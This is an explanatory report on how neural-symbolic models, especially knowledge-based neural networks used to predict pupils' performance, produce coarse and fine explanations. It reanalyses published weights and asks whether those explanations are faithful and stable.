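# Multi-level explanations in neural-symbolic systems and how they are validated

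## What does it mean for a neural-symbolic system to explain itself at several levels?

A neural-symbolic (or "neurosymbolic") system combines a trained neural network with explicit rules, logic or named concepts. The network learns from data, and people can read the symbolic part. Many designs that prioritize explanation come from education, where a model may estimate what a pupil knows or predict how the pupil will perform, and where the European Union's AI Act treats AI as high-risk. Their designers hold that such a system can explain a decision at several levels of detail, from a broad construct such as "motivation" down to a single recorded action. In this report, a construct is a named intermediate quantity that the model computes from several inputs.

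AutoThinking is a maze game that teaches computational thinking. The player steers a mouse towards cheese and away from cats by assembling icons that stand for programming commands. Hooshyar, Azevedo and Yang (2023), in *Augmenting deep neural networks with symbolic knowledge*, used the game records of 427 players in five countries to build a model that predicts whether a player's final score will be high or low. A teacher might ask why the model predicts a high score for a particular pupil.

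One answer describes the pupil in terms of constructs, as having good skills in computational thinking and a good grasp of its concepts. Another lists the pupil's actions, which correspond to individual items in a school test: debugging solutions, running simulations, saving patterns as functions, and using loops and conditionals. The last answer gives the arithmetic. The skills construct has a weight of 2.00 in the final sum and the concepts construct has a weight of 0.83, and the total has to pass a threshold of 4.64. Within the skills construct, debugging has a weight of 2.63, simulation 2.34 and functions 1.08.

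The final sum also includes three units that the first answer leaves out. Hooshyar and colleagues call them "heads", but no rule defined them and nobody has a word for what they represent. Two of them have a weight of 2.42, the largest in the final step, and the third has a weight of 1.77. An explanation that covers only skills and concepts therefore gives a teacher only part of the reason.

### Networks, rules and what lies between

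A neural network is a long calculation built from small, similar steps. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. During training, backpropagation compares the network's final output with the right answer and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This procedure doesn't assign meanings to the intermediate units, so a unit may respond to some mixture of debugging, cheese and collisions with walls, which need not correspond to anything a teacher would recognise.

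Rules start from the other end, because their terms have names before any data arrive. The AutoThinking model began with these:

```
Final_score :- CT_concepts, CT_skills.
CT_concepts :- Conditional, Loop.
CT_skills :- Debug, Simulation, Function.
```

Each line is a Horn clause, a rule with one conclusion on the left and a list of conditions on the right. The sign ":-" means "if" and the comma means "and", so the first line means that the final score is good if concepts and skills are both good. No clause leads back to itself, so the clauses form layers, as the units of a network do. This lets a designer turn a set of rules into a network.

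Converting a rule into a network unit changes its meaning, however. A Horn clause guarantees its conclusion only if every condition holds, whereas a network unit computes a weighted sum, so a strong value on one input can make up for a weak value on another. The designers have described the rules in both ways. In the 2023 study, the first rule means that performance is good if concepts and skills are good. In a later position paper, *Towards responsible AI for education*, Hooshyar, Šír and colleagues (2025) interpret a rule of the same form to mean that several constructs influence performance. A network built this way can support only the weaker claim that the constructs influence performance, not that they guarantee it.

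Training then moves the constructs away from what the experts wrote. In the worked example that both papers use, the expert rules tie metacognition (thinking about one's own learning) to goal setting, information structuring and judgement of learning. After training, the construct keeps its name but also has a strong link to time management, which was not in the rules.

### Where the symbols sit

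*Symbols and Neurons*, a July 2026 review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, sorts 273 studies by how they combine symbols and networks. In 79 of them, researchers extracted rules or other symbols from a network after training. In 71, they injected knowledge during training, and the remaining 123 were hybrids with symbols as a working part of the system. This is a sensible way to map the field, but for someone who wants an explanation, it is more useful to ask where the symbols are when the system makes a prediction.

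The levels may be part of the network's structure, as in AutoThinking. The named units are then steps in the calculation, and anyone with access to the model can look up their values for a given pupil.

They may instead sit in a separate program that reasons over the network's outputs. In a standard exercise, a network identifies handwritten digits in images and a program adds them up. If the system answers 8, the trace might show that the network classified the images as a 3 and a 5. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, point out that a person can follow such a trace from symbols to answer and correct a wrong symbol. They call the system interpretable by design only if the reasoning stays within a bounded complexity and each symbol has the same meaning in the network and the program.

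Finally, the symbols may appear only in the training objective, the quantity that training tries to minimize. The designer adds a penalty for outputs that break a rule, and training reduces this penalty along with the prediction error. The result is an ordinary network, perhaps one that follows the rules more often, with no reasoning step to inspect. Marra and colleagues therefore favour keeping the symbolic part explicit if one wants explanations. They also note that a penalty permits trade-offs, so the network may still break a rule on a new input even though that rule shaped its training.

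All of these designs are called "neural-symbolic", so it is easy to credit one design's strengths to the others. Hooshyar and colleagues list penalties in the objective among the ways to embed educational knowledge in a network. In the same part of their paper, they credit neural-symbolic AI in general with built-in transparency, thanks to its "symbolic layer". But a system whose rules were used only as penalties during training has no such layer when a teacher uses it.

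### Four things called a level

In the AutoThinking example, moving down a level meant moving from a construct to the inputs behind it. From here on, a *coarse-grained* explanation is one that uses a few constructs or rules, and a *fine-grained* one uses single inputs, weights, time steps or pixels. *Signals Are Not States* (2026), a proposal for classroom AI, shows why this step needs care. Its vocabulary separates the observation that a student is silent, which a teacher can check by looking, from the claim that the student is disengaged. Every recorded fact carries a time, a degree of confidence, a source and a cultural scope. A silent student may be bored, may be thinking, or may come from a place where pupils do not interrupt, so the claim of disengagement needs an argument.

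Other researchers use "level" for the difference between a whole model and a single prediction. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all pupils, and a local one describes what happened with one pupil. *Neural-Symbolic Knowledge Tracing* (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers both for a system that follows sixth-graders through a series of mathematics exercises. One global finding is that runs of wrong answers affect the system's updates more than signs of mastery do, but this doesn't explain why the estimate for a particular child fell on a particular day. Hooshyar and colleagues make a similar point about advice, noting that a global explanation may show that motivation matters in general without showing how much a particular student would gain from working on it.

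The levels can also be divided at the boundary between symbols and raw data, in systems where a program reasons over a network's outputs. *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2024) proposes hierarchical explanations that treat the two parts separately. Automated reasoning already has mature tools for explaining the symbolic part. The neural part is also easier to explain than a network that does everything alone, because its jobs are smaller and more focused. In the digit exercise, the upper level would explain the sum, and the lower level would identify the pixels that made the network output a 3.

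Levels of explanation can also correspond to different audiences. *Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) describes three layers. The algorithmic and domain-based layer concerns how well the explanation matches the model, the human-centred layer draws on users' own expertise, and the social layer puts the result into words that non-experts understand. The audiences include developers, owners, regulators, domain experts and the people affected by a decision. In *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explanations for Neuro-symbolic AI*, Confalonieri and Guizzardi propose fitting explanations to their readers with an ontology, a formal account of the concepts in a domain and how they relate. In their university example, every professor is a researcher and every researcher is a person. An explanation that mentions professors could refer to researchers instead, or more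 generally to people, for a reader who does not need the detail.

An explanation can be high-level in one of these senses and low-level in another. An account of one pupil in terms of motivation is local and coarse, while a ranking of every test item across all pupils is global and fine. "High-level explanation" could have any of the four meanings, and each needs its own check: whether the construct sums up its inputs properly, whether the general pattern holds for this pupil, whether the network read the raw data correctly, or whether the simpler wording is still accurate.

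The education studies show how easy it is to confuse the senses. Hooshyar and colleagues extracted both coarse and fine rules from the AutoThinking model, but these rules describe the model as a whole. The same paper's explanations of individual players come from LIME, a separate method, and concern ordinary networks that the team had trained for comparison. The pupil at the start of this section is therefore an illustration. The constructs and weights are real, but someone would still have to apply them to one player's record.

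### What the multi-level claim promises

The wording behind the multi-level claim dates from April 2025, when Hooshyar, Kikas and colleagues wrote of "multi-level explainability, from fine to coarse-grained explanations" in *Towards Responsible and Trustworthy Educational Data Mining*, a comparison of several kinds of model on Estonian pupils' mathematics results. They promised that practitioners and learning scientists would gain insight into the actual logic behind the AI's decisions, and that researchers could use the explanations to test hypotheses and refine theories of learning. In the position paper of the same month, Hooshyar and colleagues gave teachers and other stakeholders a more active role, using these explanations to "validate and refine outputs".

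The sentence comes with no definition of "fine" or "coarse". The accompanying diagrams suggest that going from coarse to fine means going from constructs to inputs, since the high-level diagram shows constructs feeding a prediction and the low-level one shows test indicators feeding the constructs.

Insight into the logic of a decision is a claim about the model and can be tested by examining it, whereas hypothesis testing makes a claim about pupils and needs much more evidence. In the AutoThinking study, the skills construct had more than twice the weight of the concepts construct. Hooshyar and colleagues concluded that skills play the larger part in predicting performance and that the experts' initial knowledge could be revised accordingly. But they had measured the weights of two units in one trained network. The result bears on a theory of computational thinking only if the unit called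 "skills" measures skills and the result recurs on other data. That unit also draws on the small and big cheeses a player collects, with weights of 0.21 and 0.45, and they warn that players can collect plenty of cheese by luck. They also name the lack of other datasets as a limitation.

Validation by teachers assumes that a teacher can tell whether an explanation is right by looking at it. Researchers have seldom tested such assumptions; Stan and colleagues found few studies with human subjects across their review.

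### Built-in and post-hoc, faithful and plausible

A built-in explanation comes from the model's own structure, which a person can read. As early as the 1970s, the medical expert system MYCIN could list the rules that had led it to a diagnosis. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training, usually because the model has no readable structure. LIME and SHAP are the dominant post-hoc methods in education. LIME makes small changes to the inputs around one case, records how the model's output changes, and fits a weighted sum that imitates the model near that case. SHAP divides the gap between one prediction and the model's average prediction among the inputs, according to what each adds in combination with the others.

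Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. Fidelity is narrower and easier to measure. It is the share of cases in which the explanation, used as a predictor, gives the same output as the model. If a set of extracted rules agrees with a network on 95 pupils out of 100, its fidelity is 95 per cent, but the rules may still reach those answers in a different way. For example, a network that relies on cheese and a rule that relies on debugging will give the same answer for every pupil who has plenty of both. Later sections cover formal tests that can distinguish such cases.

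Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation seems right to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Marra and colleagues take an example from earlier work, in which a driving system must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Since both call for the same action, the network may learn to report a red light whenever it meets a pedestrian. The car then brakes for a pedestrian at a crossing, but the reason recorded in the trace is a red light. A passenger would find this explanation plausible, because the rule is correct, the car did the right thing, and crossings often have lights. The mistake becomes visible only if someone reuses the network in an emergency vehicle, which may cross on red but must still stop for pedestrians.

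The trace in this example is partly correct, because the program did go from "red light" to "stop". The error is one level down, in the network, where the passenger cannot see it. Marra and colleagues say that such explanations are faithful to the explicit symbolic computation but do not explain how the network produced its symbols. A built-in explanation can therefore describe its own step accurately and still mislead about the decision.

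Fluent language makes it even easier for an explanation to seem plausible. Hooshyar and colleagues warn that explanations generated by large language models are not faithful accounts of how those models reach their decisions. Bello and colleagues use language models to word explanations for the public. These positions are compatible, because a language model that rephrases another method's output is not explaining itself. But in Bello and colleagues' scheme, the first layer deals with whether the explanation matches the model, while non-experts read the third. A parent who receives a clear paragraph about a child's motivation cannot tell from it whether the reworded explanation still matches the model.

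## How does a network built from rules produce a coarse and a fine explanation?

The AutoThinking model is a knowledge-based artificial neural network (KBANN), a design that Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik developed at the University of Wisconsin in the early 1990s. In *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (1994), they compared it to teaching a student with both a definition and a set of examples. The rules are the definition. They may be incomplete or partly wrong, and training on examples corrects them. Each rule has its own unit in the network, so one can inspect that unit after training to see what it now computes. The links into the output provide the coarse explanation, and the links from the inputs to each construct provide the fine one.

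### From rules to units

Each part of a rule set has a counterpart in the network. The final conclusion becomes the output unit, intermediate conclusions become hidden units (those between the inputs and the output), and observed facts become inputs. Each condition of a rule becomes a link with a heavy weight, usually 4. Each unit also has a threshold, and it switches on when its weighted sum exceeds that threshold. For a rule with P conditions, Towell and Shavlik set the threshold at (P − ½) times the weight. The unit's output then follows a smooth step from 0 to 1:

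```
output = 1 / (1 + e^-(weighted sum - threshold))
```

The AutoThinking rule that ties skills in computational thinking to debugging, simulation and functions has three conditions, which give a threshold of 2.5 × 4 = 10. If each input is either yes or no, a player who does all three produces a sum of 12 and an output of 0.88, while a player who does only two produces a sum of 8 and an output of 0.12. Before training, the unit therefore closely approximates the Horn clause.

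Some rule sets have two rules for the same conclusion. If the conditions of both rules fed a single unit, a mix of conditions from the two could activate it even though neither rule was satisfied. KBANN therefore gives each rule its own intermediate unit. The three AutoThinking rules contain no such alternatives, so they translate directly.

A network with only these parts could learn little that the experts had not thought of, so KBANN adds to it. The AutoThinking rules mention five of the nine recorded inputs, and the network also includes the other four: small cheeses, big cheeses, arrow commands and collisions with walls. The designer may also add spare hidden units, which no rule defines. The AutoThinking network has three, on the same level as "concepts" and "skills". KBANN then adds links with a weight of zero so that every unit connects to every unit one level up. Finally, it adds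 a tiny random number to every weight, because otherwise the spare units would start out identical, receive identical corrections and stay identical throughout training.

### What training can change

Backpropagation then adjusts all the weights, including the heavy ones that came from the rules. Nothing in the basic method protects the experts' links.

Being able to depart from the rules is useful when the rules are poor. Towell and Shavlik tested KBANN on 106 DNA sequences, half of which were promoters, short stretches that precede genes. The rules they had taken from the biological literature recognised none of the promoters. After training, the network built from those rules made fewer errors than six methods that learned from examples alone. It also needed only about 15 examples to come within five percentage points of the error rate it reached with 80, whereas an ordinary network needed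 more than 50. On a larger DNA dataset, KBANN lost its advantage when all the training examples were available. The ordinary network was then about two percentage points better, and Towell and Shavlik suggest that the rules may have been limiting KBANN's accuracy. Because KBANN did best with few examples, it is a reasonable choice for education, where samples of a few hundred pupils are common.

The same freedom is a risk for explanation, however, because a unit can keep its name while its weights move away from the rule that justified the name. Towell and Shavlik describe two ways to limit this. A designer can add a penalty that grows as the weights move away from their starting values. They say this makes the trained network easier to interpret, but they did not use it in these experiments. A designer can also freeze a unit by fixing its incoming weights and threshold. They did this for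 some units in the network for the larger DNA dataset because those units stood for definitions. An education researcher could do the same for a construct whose definition is not up for revision.

### Reading the rules back

Some extraction methods work from a network's weights and others only from its behaviour. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) lists KBANN's method among the earliest to use the weights. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) based this method on the assumptions that every unit is either fully on or fully off, so a link carries its whole weight or nothing, and that training does not significantly alter what the units mean, so their original names still apply. The meanings were usually stable in the networks they examined, but they acknowledged earlier work suggesting that this may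 not hold in general.

The MofN algorithm treats links with similar weights as interchangeable. It clusters them, gives every link in a cluster the average weight, and removes clusters that don't affect whether the unit switches on. It then retrains the thresholds with the weights fixed, and writes each unit as a weighted sum with a threshold. Where possible, it turns the sum into rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions". For example, suppose a unit switches on when its sum exceeds 10, and B, C, D and E each add 5.1 while X, Y and Z each add 3.5. The unit switches on if any two of B, C, D and E are true, if one of them and two of X, Y and Z are true, or if X, Y and Z are all true.

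Extracted rules can be informative even when they contradict the experts. The original promoter rules required a certain "conformation", or twist, of the DNA, but the extracted rules left it out because, after training, it no longer affected the network's output. Extraction can therefore reveal that a named construct is still in the network but no longer used.

Towell and Shavlik also measured fidelity, which is how often the extracted rules gave the same answer as the network. On the training examples, fidelity was 99 per cent for promoters and 93 per cent for the larger dataset. But when the network was wrong, the rules reproduced its answer only 10 and 31 per cent of the time, respectively. The rules were therefore least faithful on the network's errors, where people disputing a decision most need an explanation.

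The AutoThinking study has no comparable figure. Hooshyar and Yang, who wrote it with one other researcher, had earlier argued in *Neural-symbolic computing* (2021) that an extraction algorithm "must be demonstrably correct", so that every extracted rule is guaranteed to be a rule of the network. The published AutoThinking rules are not simplified beyond weighted sums with thresholds, and they keep links with weights as small as 0.007. They look close to a full printout of the network, which makes them hard for a teacher to read but very useful for checking the coarse explanation.

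### How well the model predicts

Of the 427 players, 364 had a high final score and 63 had a low one. Hooshyar and colleagues compared the KBANN with an ordinary deep network trained on the same data. Because low scores were rare, they also trained two versions of the ordinary network on data with artificial players added. One version used SMOTE, a standard method for generating extra examples of a rare class, and the other used an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct data.

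The results below come from the journal version of the study, Hooshyar, Azevedo and Yang (2024), *Augmenting Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Educational Knowledge*. The paper gives percentages, which are consistent with a test set of 85 players, 16 with low scores and 69 with high ones. The head counts in the table are based on this inferred split.

| Model | Accuracy | Low performers found, of 16 | High performers found, of 69 |
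|---|---|---|---|
| KBANN | 84.71% | 13 (81%) | 59 |
| Ordinary network | 83.53% | 12 (75%) | 59 |
| Ordinary network with SMOTE | 82.35% | 11 (69%) | 59 |
| Ordinary network with autoencoder | 83.53% | 11 (69%) | 60 |

The KBANN found one more low performer than the plain network, and the two models otherwise performed equally. Predicting a high score for every one of these players would be 81 per cent accurate but would find no low performers. Of the 23 players the KBANN classed as low, 10 had scored high.

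Hooshyar and colleagues conclude that the KBANN generalizes best and attribute this to the educational knowledge in it. A difference of one player cannot support either claim. Another split of the data, or other random starting weights, could easily reverse the order. For their DNA results, Towell and Shavlik trained networks from ten different starting points on eleven orderings of the examples. They also built a control network with the structure of a KBANN but random starting weights, to separate the effect of the rules' content from that of the network's shape. The AutoThinking comparison lacks such a control, which would be valuable because its ordinary networks have a different shape from the KBANN.

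On this evidence, the KBANN predicts about as well as the alternatives. If its explanations were better, that would be a good reason to prefer it.

### What produces a high score

The top line of the rule table is the source of the coarse explanation. It predicts a high score when this sum exceeds 4.64:

```
0.83 × CT_concepts + 2.00 × CT_skills
  + 1.77 × unit_1 + 2.42 × unit_2 + 2.42 × unit_3
```

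Hooshyar and colleagues interpret this line to mean that the model predicts a high score for players who are good at the skills and concepts of computational thinking, and at whatever other skills the unnamed units relate to. Since both named constructs are included in the sum, they conclude that the model "complies with the introduced causal relationships". In their later comparison on Estonian pupils, published in 2025, Hooshyar and colleagues report that the AutoThinking model captured causal relationships accurately.

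The weights allow a stricter check, which the paper does not carry out. If each unit is either on or off, as in Towell and Shavlik's method, "concepts" and "skills" together contribute 2.83, far short of the 4.64 needed for a high score. Adding unnamed unit 1 raises the sum only to 4.60. Units 2 and 3 together contribute 4.83, which is enough to produce a high score with every other unit off.

There are 32 ways to switch five units on and off, and 16 of them give a high score. Two rules in the M-of-N style cover all 16:

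```
Final_score :- unit_2, unit_3.
Final_score :- 1 of {unit_2, unit_3}
               and 2 of {CT_concepts, CT_skills, unit_1}.
```

The experts' rule made the final score depend only on concepts and skills. In the trained network, having both is neither necessary nor sufficient for a high score. If the unnamed units 2 and 3 are both on, the model predicts a high score regardless of "concepts" and "skills", and if both units are off, it predicts a low one. "Concepts" and "skills" can affect the prediction only when exactly one of the two unnamed units is on.

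In the rules above, the larger weight on "skills" never changes a prediction, because any two of "concepts", "skills" and unit 1 are enough to complete the sum and no single one is. Hooshyar and colleagues took the larger weight as a sign that skills matter more than concepts, but the two constructs are interchangeable in these rules. The weight could make a difference if the units took values between 0 and 1, as they can in a real network. Finding out how often it does would require the units' values for actual players, which the paper does not give.

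The links from the experts' constructs to the final score started with large weights, and those from the spare units started near zero. Training reversed this order for units 2 and 3, probably because of the correlations in the training data. The number of small cheeses had a correlation of 0.89 with the final score, while simulation, the strongest of the five inputs in the experts' rules, reached only 0.19. Debugging and functions were below 0.07. A unit that tracks the number of small cheeses would therefore help the network predict the score.

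### What the unnamed units respond to

Units 2 and 3 are near-duplicates. Their thresholds are 2.88 and 2.87, and these are their weights for the inputs that matter most to the question:

| Input | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Big cheese | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Small cheese | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Function | −0.44 | −0.44 |
| Loop | −0.05 | −0.09 |
| Conditional | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Debug | −0.05 | −0.05 |
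| Simulation | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Arrow | −0.05 | −0.03 |

Only cheese has a positive weight. All five actions that the experts listed as signs of computational thinking count against the player. Hooshyar and colleagues note that the unnamed units combine supporting inputs, such as cheese, with contradicting ones, such as loops and debugging, but they do not connect this with these units' weight in the final sum.

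Cheese is a poor sign of skill because players can collect it by luck, but it predicts the score well, so a model is not wrong to use it. Explaining that prediction in terms of computational thinking is a problem, though, because a high score based on cheese is little evidence of how well the player understands loops.

The lower lines of the table better support the authors' reading. In the "concepts" unit, loops and conditionals each have a weight of 3.00, against 0.25 for small cheese. In the "skills" unit, debugging and simulation also far outweigh both kinds of cheese. Within each construct, the inputs the experts chose have kept the largest weights.

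### Weights depend on the scale of the inputs

A weight's contribution depends on the input it multiplies, so the largest weight may not make the largest contribution. Towell and Shavlik's DNA inputs were all 0 or 1, so the weights were comparable. The AutoThinking inputs are counts with very different ranges. Players collected up to 74 small cheeses, with an average of 63, but used debugging only 0.8 times on average. Designers often rescale such inputs before training, but it is unclear from the description of the experiment whether the team did so. The rule table offers some clues, assuming it describes the whole network.

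One common choice is to scale every input to between 0 and 1. The "skills" sum could then reach at most 6.71, for a player with 1 on every helpful input and 0 on the rest, which is below its threshold of 8.52. The unnamed units have maximum sums of 1.14, 0.95 and 0.94, also below their thresholds of 2.28, 2.88 and 2.87. Only "concepts" could switch on, and it would add just 0.83 to the final sum, which has a threshold of 4.64. Even if the units could take intermediate values, the final sum would stay at about 2.0 or below. The model would therefore predict a low score for everyone, whereas the actual model predicted a high score for 62 of the 85 test players.

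Another common scaling expresses each input as its distance from the average, in standard deviations. Units 2 and 3 would then switch on only for players with four big cheeses, the maximum. Given the published average of 1.6 and standard deviation of 0.7, at most about one player in ten can have collected that many, so this scaling also gives far too few high predictions.

Raw counts fit, since a player with exactly average counts switches on "concepts", "skills" and unit 3, for a total of 5.25 and a high prediction, as expected when most players score high. This is an inference from the table, and the team may have used a less common scaling. If the inputs were raw counts, the small weights on small cheese matter a lot, because 42 small cheeses are enough to switch on "skills" with every other input at zero. A player with average numbers of cheeses and arrows would switch on both "skills"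 and "concepts" without using debugging, simulation, functions, loops or conditionals.

One of the test players shows what this would do to an explanation. Hooshyar and colleagues describe a player who collected 70 small cheeses, used 76 arrows, hit the wall 9 times and never used a conditional. The player's true score was low, and the ordinary network wrongly predicted a high one. The paper does not list this player's other five inputs. Setting them all to zero gives the following sums on raw counts:

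| Unit | Sum | Threshold | Contribution to the final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 12.18 | 4.61 | 0.83 |
| Skills | 12.95 | 8.52 | 2.00 |
| Unnamed unit 1 | 3.14 | 2.28 | 1.77 |
| Unnamed unit 2 | 2.92 | 2.88 | 2.42 |
| Unnamed unit 3 | 4.23 | 2.87 | 2.42 |

Every unit is on, and the total of 9.43 is more than twice what a high prediction requires. A teacher who asked for the coarse explanation would read that this pupil is good at both the skills and the concepts of computational thinking. The fine explanation would show that nearly all of the total came from small cheeses. The real KBANN's prediction for this player and the five missing inputs are unknown, but the example shows how the table can produce a very favorable explanation for a low performer.

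The conclusion about raw counts has limits. Debugging and simulation would still matter for players with little cheese, since the contribution of four simulations to "skills" exceeds its threshold. In the "concepts" unit, the average player's loops and conditionals contribute 29.0, compared with 15.6 from small cheese. The experts' inputs therefore contribute substantially to the constructs, but they are often not needed to switch them on.

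Hooshyar and colleagues contrast the KBANN with the ordinary networks, which in their view relied on the spurious link between cheese and the score. They judged the ordinary networks with LIME, whose reliability a later section examines, and the KBANN by its own weights. These methods measure different things, so the contrast is weaker than it looks. Judged by its weights, the KBANN also depends heavily on cheese, mostly through units that are left out of the coarse explanation because they have no name.

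The team could settle much of this with its existing trained network. It could fix "concepts" and "skills" at zero for all 85 test players and count how many predictions change, which would show directly how much the named constructs matter. If it also published the scale of the inputs, readers would not have to infer it.

An advantage of the method is that an outsider can do this analysis with a published table and a calculator, which an ordinary deep network would not allow. A partial remedy is to use the table to name the unnamed units. In later work on school data, Hooshyar and colleagues labeled one such unit after training. Here, units 2 and 3 could be called something like "collects cheese in few moves", since cheese raises them and arrows lower them. A coarse explanation that included this label would be less favorable to the theory of computational thinking, but it would show a teacher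 what the prediction mostly depends on.

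## Do the coarse and fine levels tell the same story about the same pupils?

Hooshyar, Kikas and colleagues named one of these units in their comparison of models on Estonian pupils' mathematics results. Their study also allows a better comparison of the levels of explanation than AutoThinking does. They published coarse and fine explanations of a KBANN for two kinds of mathematical knowledge and trained it with two pass marks, so a reader can see how much the explanation depends on the choice of pass mark.

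### The pupils and the rules

The data cover 453 pupils, 225 of them boys, from 33 schools. The pupils took a web-based test of self-regulated learning (how they plan, monitor and motivate their own learning) in 2018, when they were in grade 3. In 2022 they sat the national mathematics test for grade 7, which had 31 tasks on factual and procedural knowledge and 17 on conceptual knowledge. The team used the grade 3 measures to predict pupils' results on each of these two sets of tasks separately.

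Some of those measures are questionnaire answers, such as whether a child puts effort into learning because it is fun or to avoid feeling ashamed. Others record behaviour in attention and memory tasks. In the attention task, pupils had one minute to mark every "sinine" (Estonian for "blue") among 243 words, and then did it again. In the memory task, they studied 21 words, read a text about how to memorise, and then repeated the task.

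Five rules organise these measures. The first makes performance depend on metacognition, cognition, motivation and "learnt knowledge", and the other four connect each construct to its own measures. "Learnt knowledge" covers the words a child recognised in the second memory task, the strategy the child used there, and comprehension of the text. None of this is mathematics, but a teacher who reads that a prediction about mathematics depends on learnt knowledge will probably assume the term means mathematical knowledge.

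As in AutoThinking, the network has an extra unit that no rule defines, and inputs can feed constructs other than their own. The researchers scaled all inputs to between 0 and 1, which makes these weights easier to compare than AutoThinking's.

They then divided the pupils into low and high performers in two ways. One version split them at the mean, which gives two groups of similar size. The other separated the lowest quarter from the rest, because schools most need to find struggling pupils. In that version, the "high" performers include many pupils who are below average.

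### How many struggling pupils the models found

The study compares seven types of model: a decision tree, rule induction, a random forest, logistic regression, a Bayesian network, an ordinary neural network and the KBANN. The paper gives only percentages, but those for both networks fit a test set of 91 pupils in all four tasks, and the head counts below are inferred from that fit. A false alarm is a pupil the model wrongly classed as low.

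| Knowledge and pass mark | Low performers | KBANN found | KBANN false alarms | Plain network found | Plain network false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, mean | 41 | 29 | 19 | 27 | 19 |
| Conceptual, mean | 45 | 31 | 14 | 29 | 17 |
| Factual, lowest quarter | 25 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Conceptual, lowest quarter | 25 | 19 | 23 | 4 | 7 |

With the pass mark at the mean, the two networks are hard to tell apart. The KBANN's best result is for factual knowledge in the lowest quarter, where it identified 68 per cent of low performers and the plain network identified 32 per cent. With only 25 such pupils, the 95 per cent intervals are wide, at about 48 to 83 per cent for the KBANN and 17 to 52 per cent for the plain network. Still, a gap of nine pupils is much harder to attribute to chance than the one-player gap between the models in AutoThinking.

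For conceptual knowledge, the KBANN found 19 of the 25 low performers but flagged 42 pupils in total, so its precision was 45 per cent. It classed 68 per cent of all pupils correctly, whereas a model that never flagged anyone would have been right for 73 per cent. This many false flags may be acceptable if a flag leads to a friendly conversation and extra exercises, but much less so if it puts a child in a lower set.

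The number of pupils a model finds also depends on its threshold for flagging a pupil. Every model here flagged a pupil when it put the probability of low performance above one half. The area under the curve (AUC) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen low performer as more at risk than a randomly chosen other pupil, so guessing would score 50 per cent. For factual knowledge in the lowest quarter, the KBANN scored 79 per cent, the random forest 78 and the plain network 76. With so few pupils, the standard error of each figure is about six points. The random forest therefore ranked pupils about as well as the KBANN, but it found only 4 of the 25 because it rarely put anyone's risk above one half. A lower threshold would have found more of them, with more false alarms.

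Hooshyar and colleagues believe that the rules compensated for the shortage of low performers in the training data. That is possible, but the KBANN may simply give higher risk estimates than the other models. Like the AutoThinking study, this one has no control network with the same architecture but without the rules, so we can't tell these explanations apart. The logistic regression results also contain an error. With the pass mark at the mean, that model reportedly recognised 54 per cent of low performers and 48 per cent of high performers in factual knowledge. Its overall accuracy must lie between those two figures, but the paper gives 64 per cent.

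### The construct order changes with the pass mark

The coarse explanation ranks the constructs by their weight in the final sum. These are the rankings that the paper describes:

| Rank | Factual, mean | Factual, lowest quarter | Conceptual, lowest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learnt knowledge | Cognition | Learnt knowledge |
| 2 | Metacognition | Learnt knowledge | Motivation |
| 3 | Motivation | Motivation | Cognition |
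| 4 | Cognition | Metacognition | Metacognition |

The first two columns concern the same test and study group. Changing the pass mark moved cognition from last place to first and metacognition from second place to last. Judging by the head counts, fewer than one pupil in five changed from "low" to "high". A school planning its support from the first model might invest in metacognition, whereas with the second model it would focus on attention and reasoning.

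The change could be real. Poor attention might separate struggling pupils from everyone else, while metacognition might separate good pupils from average ones. *SRL Components Predicting Math Results in Estonian Middle School* (2026), a study of 658 pupils, examined the bottom and top quarters separately for a similar reason. It found that quick and frequent requests for help predicted being in the bottom quarter for conceptual knowledge.

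But the new pass mark also meant a new training run. The researchers kept the proportions of the two labels similar in the training and test sets, so changing the labels probably put different pupils in the training set. The random starting weights may have differed too. Either difference could change the order of constructs with similar weights.

In other models, explanations can vary considerably with a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples, according to earlier evidence cited in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026). The "Rashomon effect" is the existence of many models that predict about equally well for different reasons. In education, *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) measured this variation on four online courses. For each course, it trained five networks that differed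 only in their random seed and explained their predictions for 100 students. The importance of individual inputs varied widely between the five networks, but much less when the explanation method was rerun with a new seed on the same network.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) draws the same distinction between variation from retraining and variation from the explanation method. The distinction matters for a KBANN because its weights can be read directly, without a separate explanation method. This removes the variation from the explanation method, which was the smaller of the two in the online courses, but not the variation from retraining.

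A KBANN might still be more stable than an ordinary network, because the rules give its main links the same heavy weights at the start of every run. Hooshyar and colleagues report no repeated runs and no check on the stability of the explanations. They did use ten-fold cross-validation, which trains a model ten times on different parts of the data, so they could have compared the order of the constructs across those ten networks with little extra work.

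A more thorough version would train many networks on resampled groups of pupils and report how often each construct came first. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025), which addresses the same problem in genetics, cites work showing that importance estimates become stable when researchers calculate them across many good models and many variations of the data. If cognition came first in 90 per cent of networks trained on the Estonian pupils with one pass mark and 10 per cent with the other, the reversal would be a finding about pupils. If each construct came first about a quarter of the time, the ranking would mean very little.

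### Seven models, several explanations

With the pass mark at the mean, all seven models were between 63 and 67 per cent accurate on factual knowledge, but their explanations differed. The decision tree first split the pupils by how many words they remembered in the first memory task. LIME ranked controlled motivation, meaning effort that comes from pressure or shame, as the most important input to the random forest. In the Bayesian network, attention was the strongest direct influence. SHAP ranked gender highest for the plain neural network.

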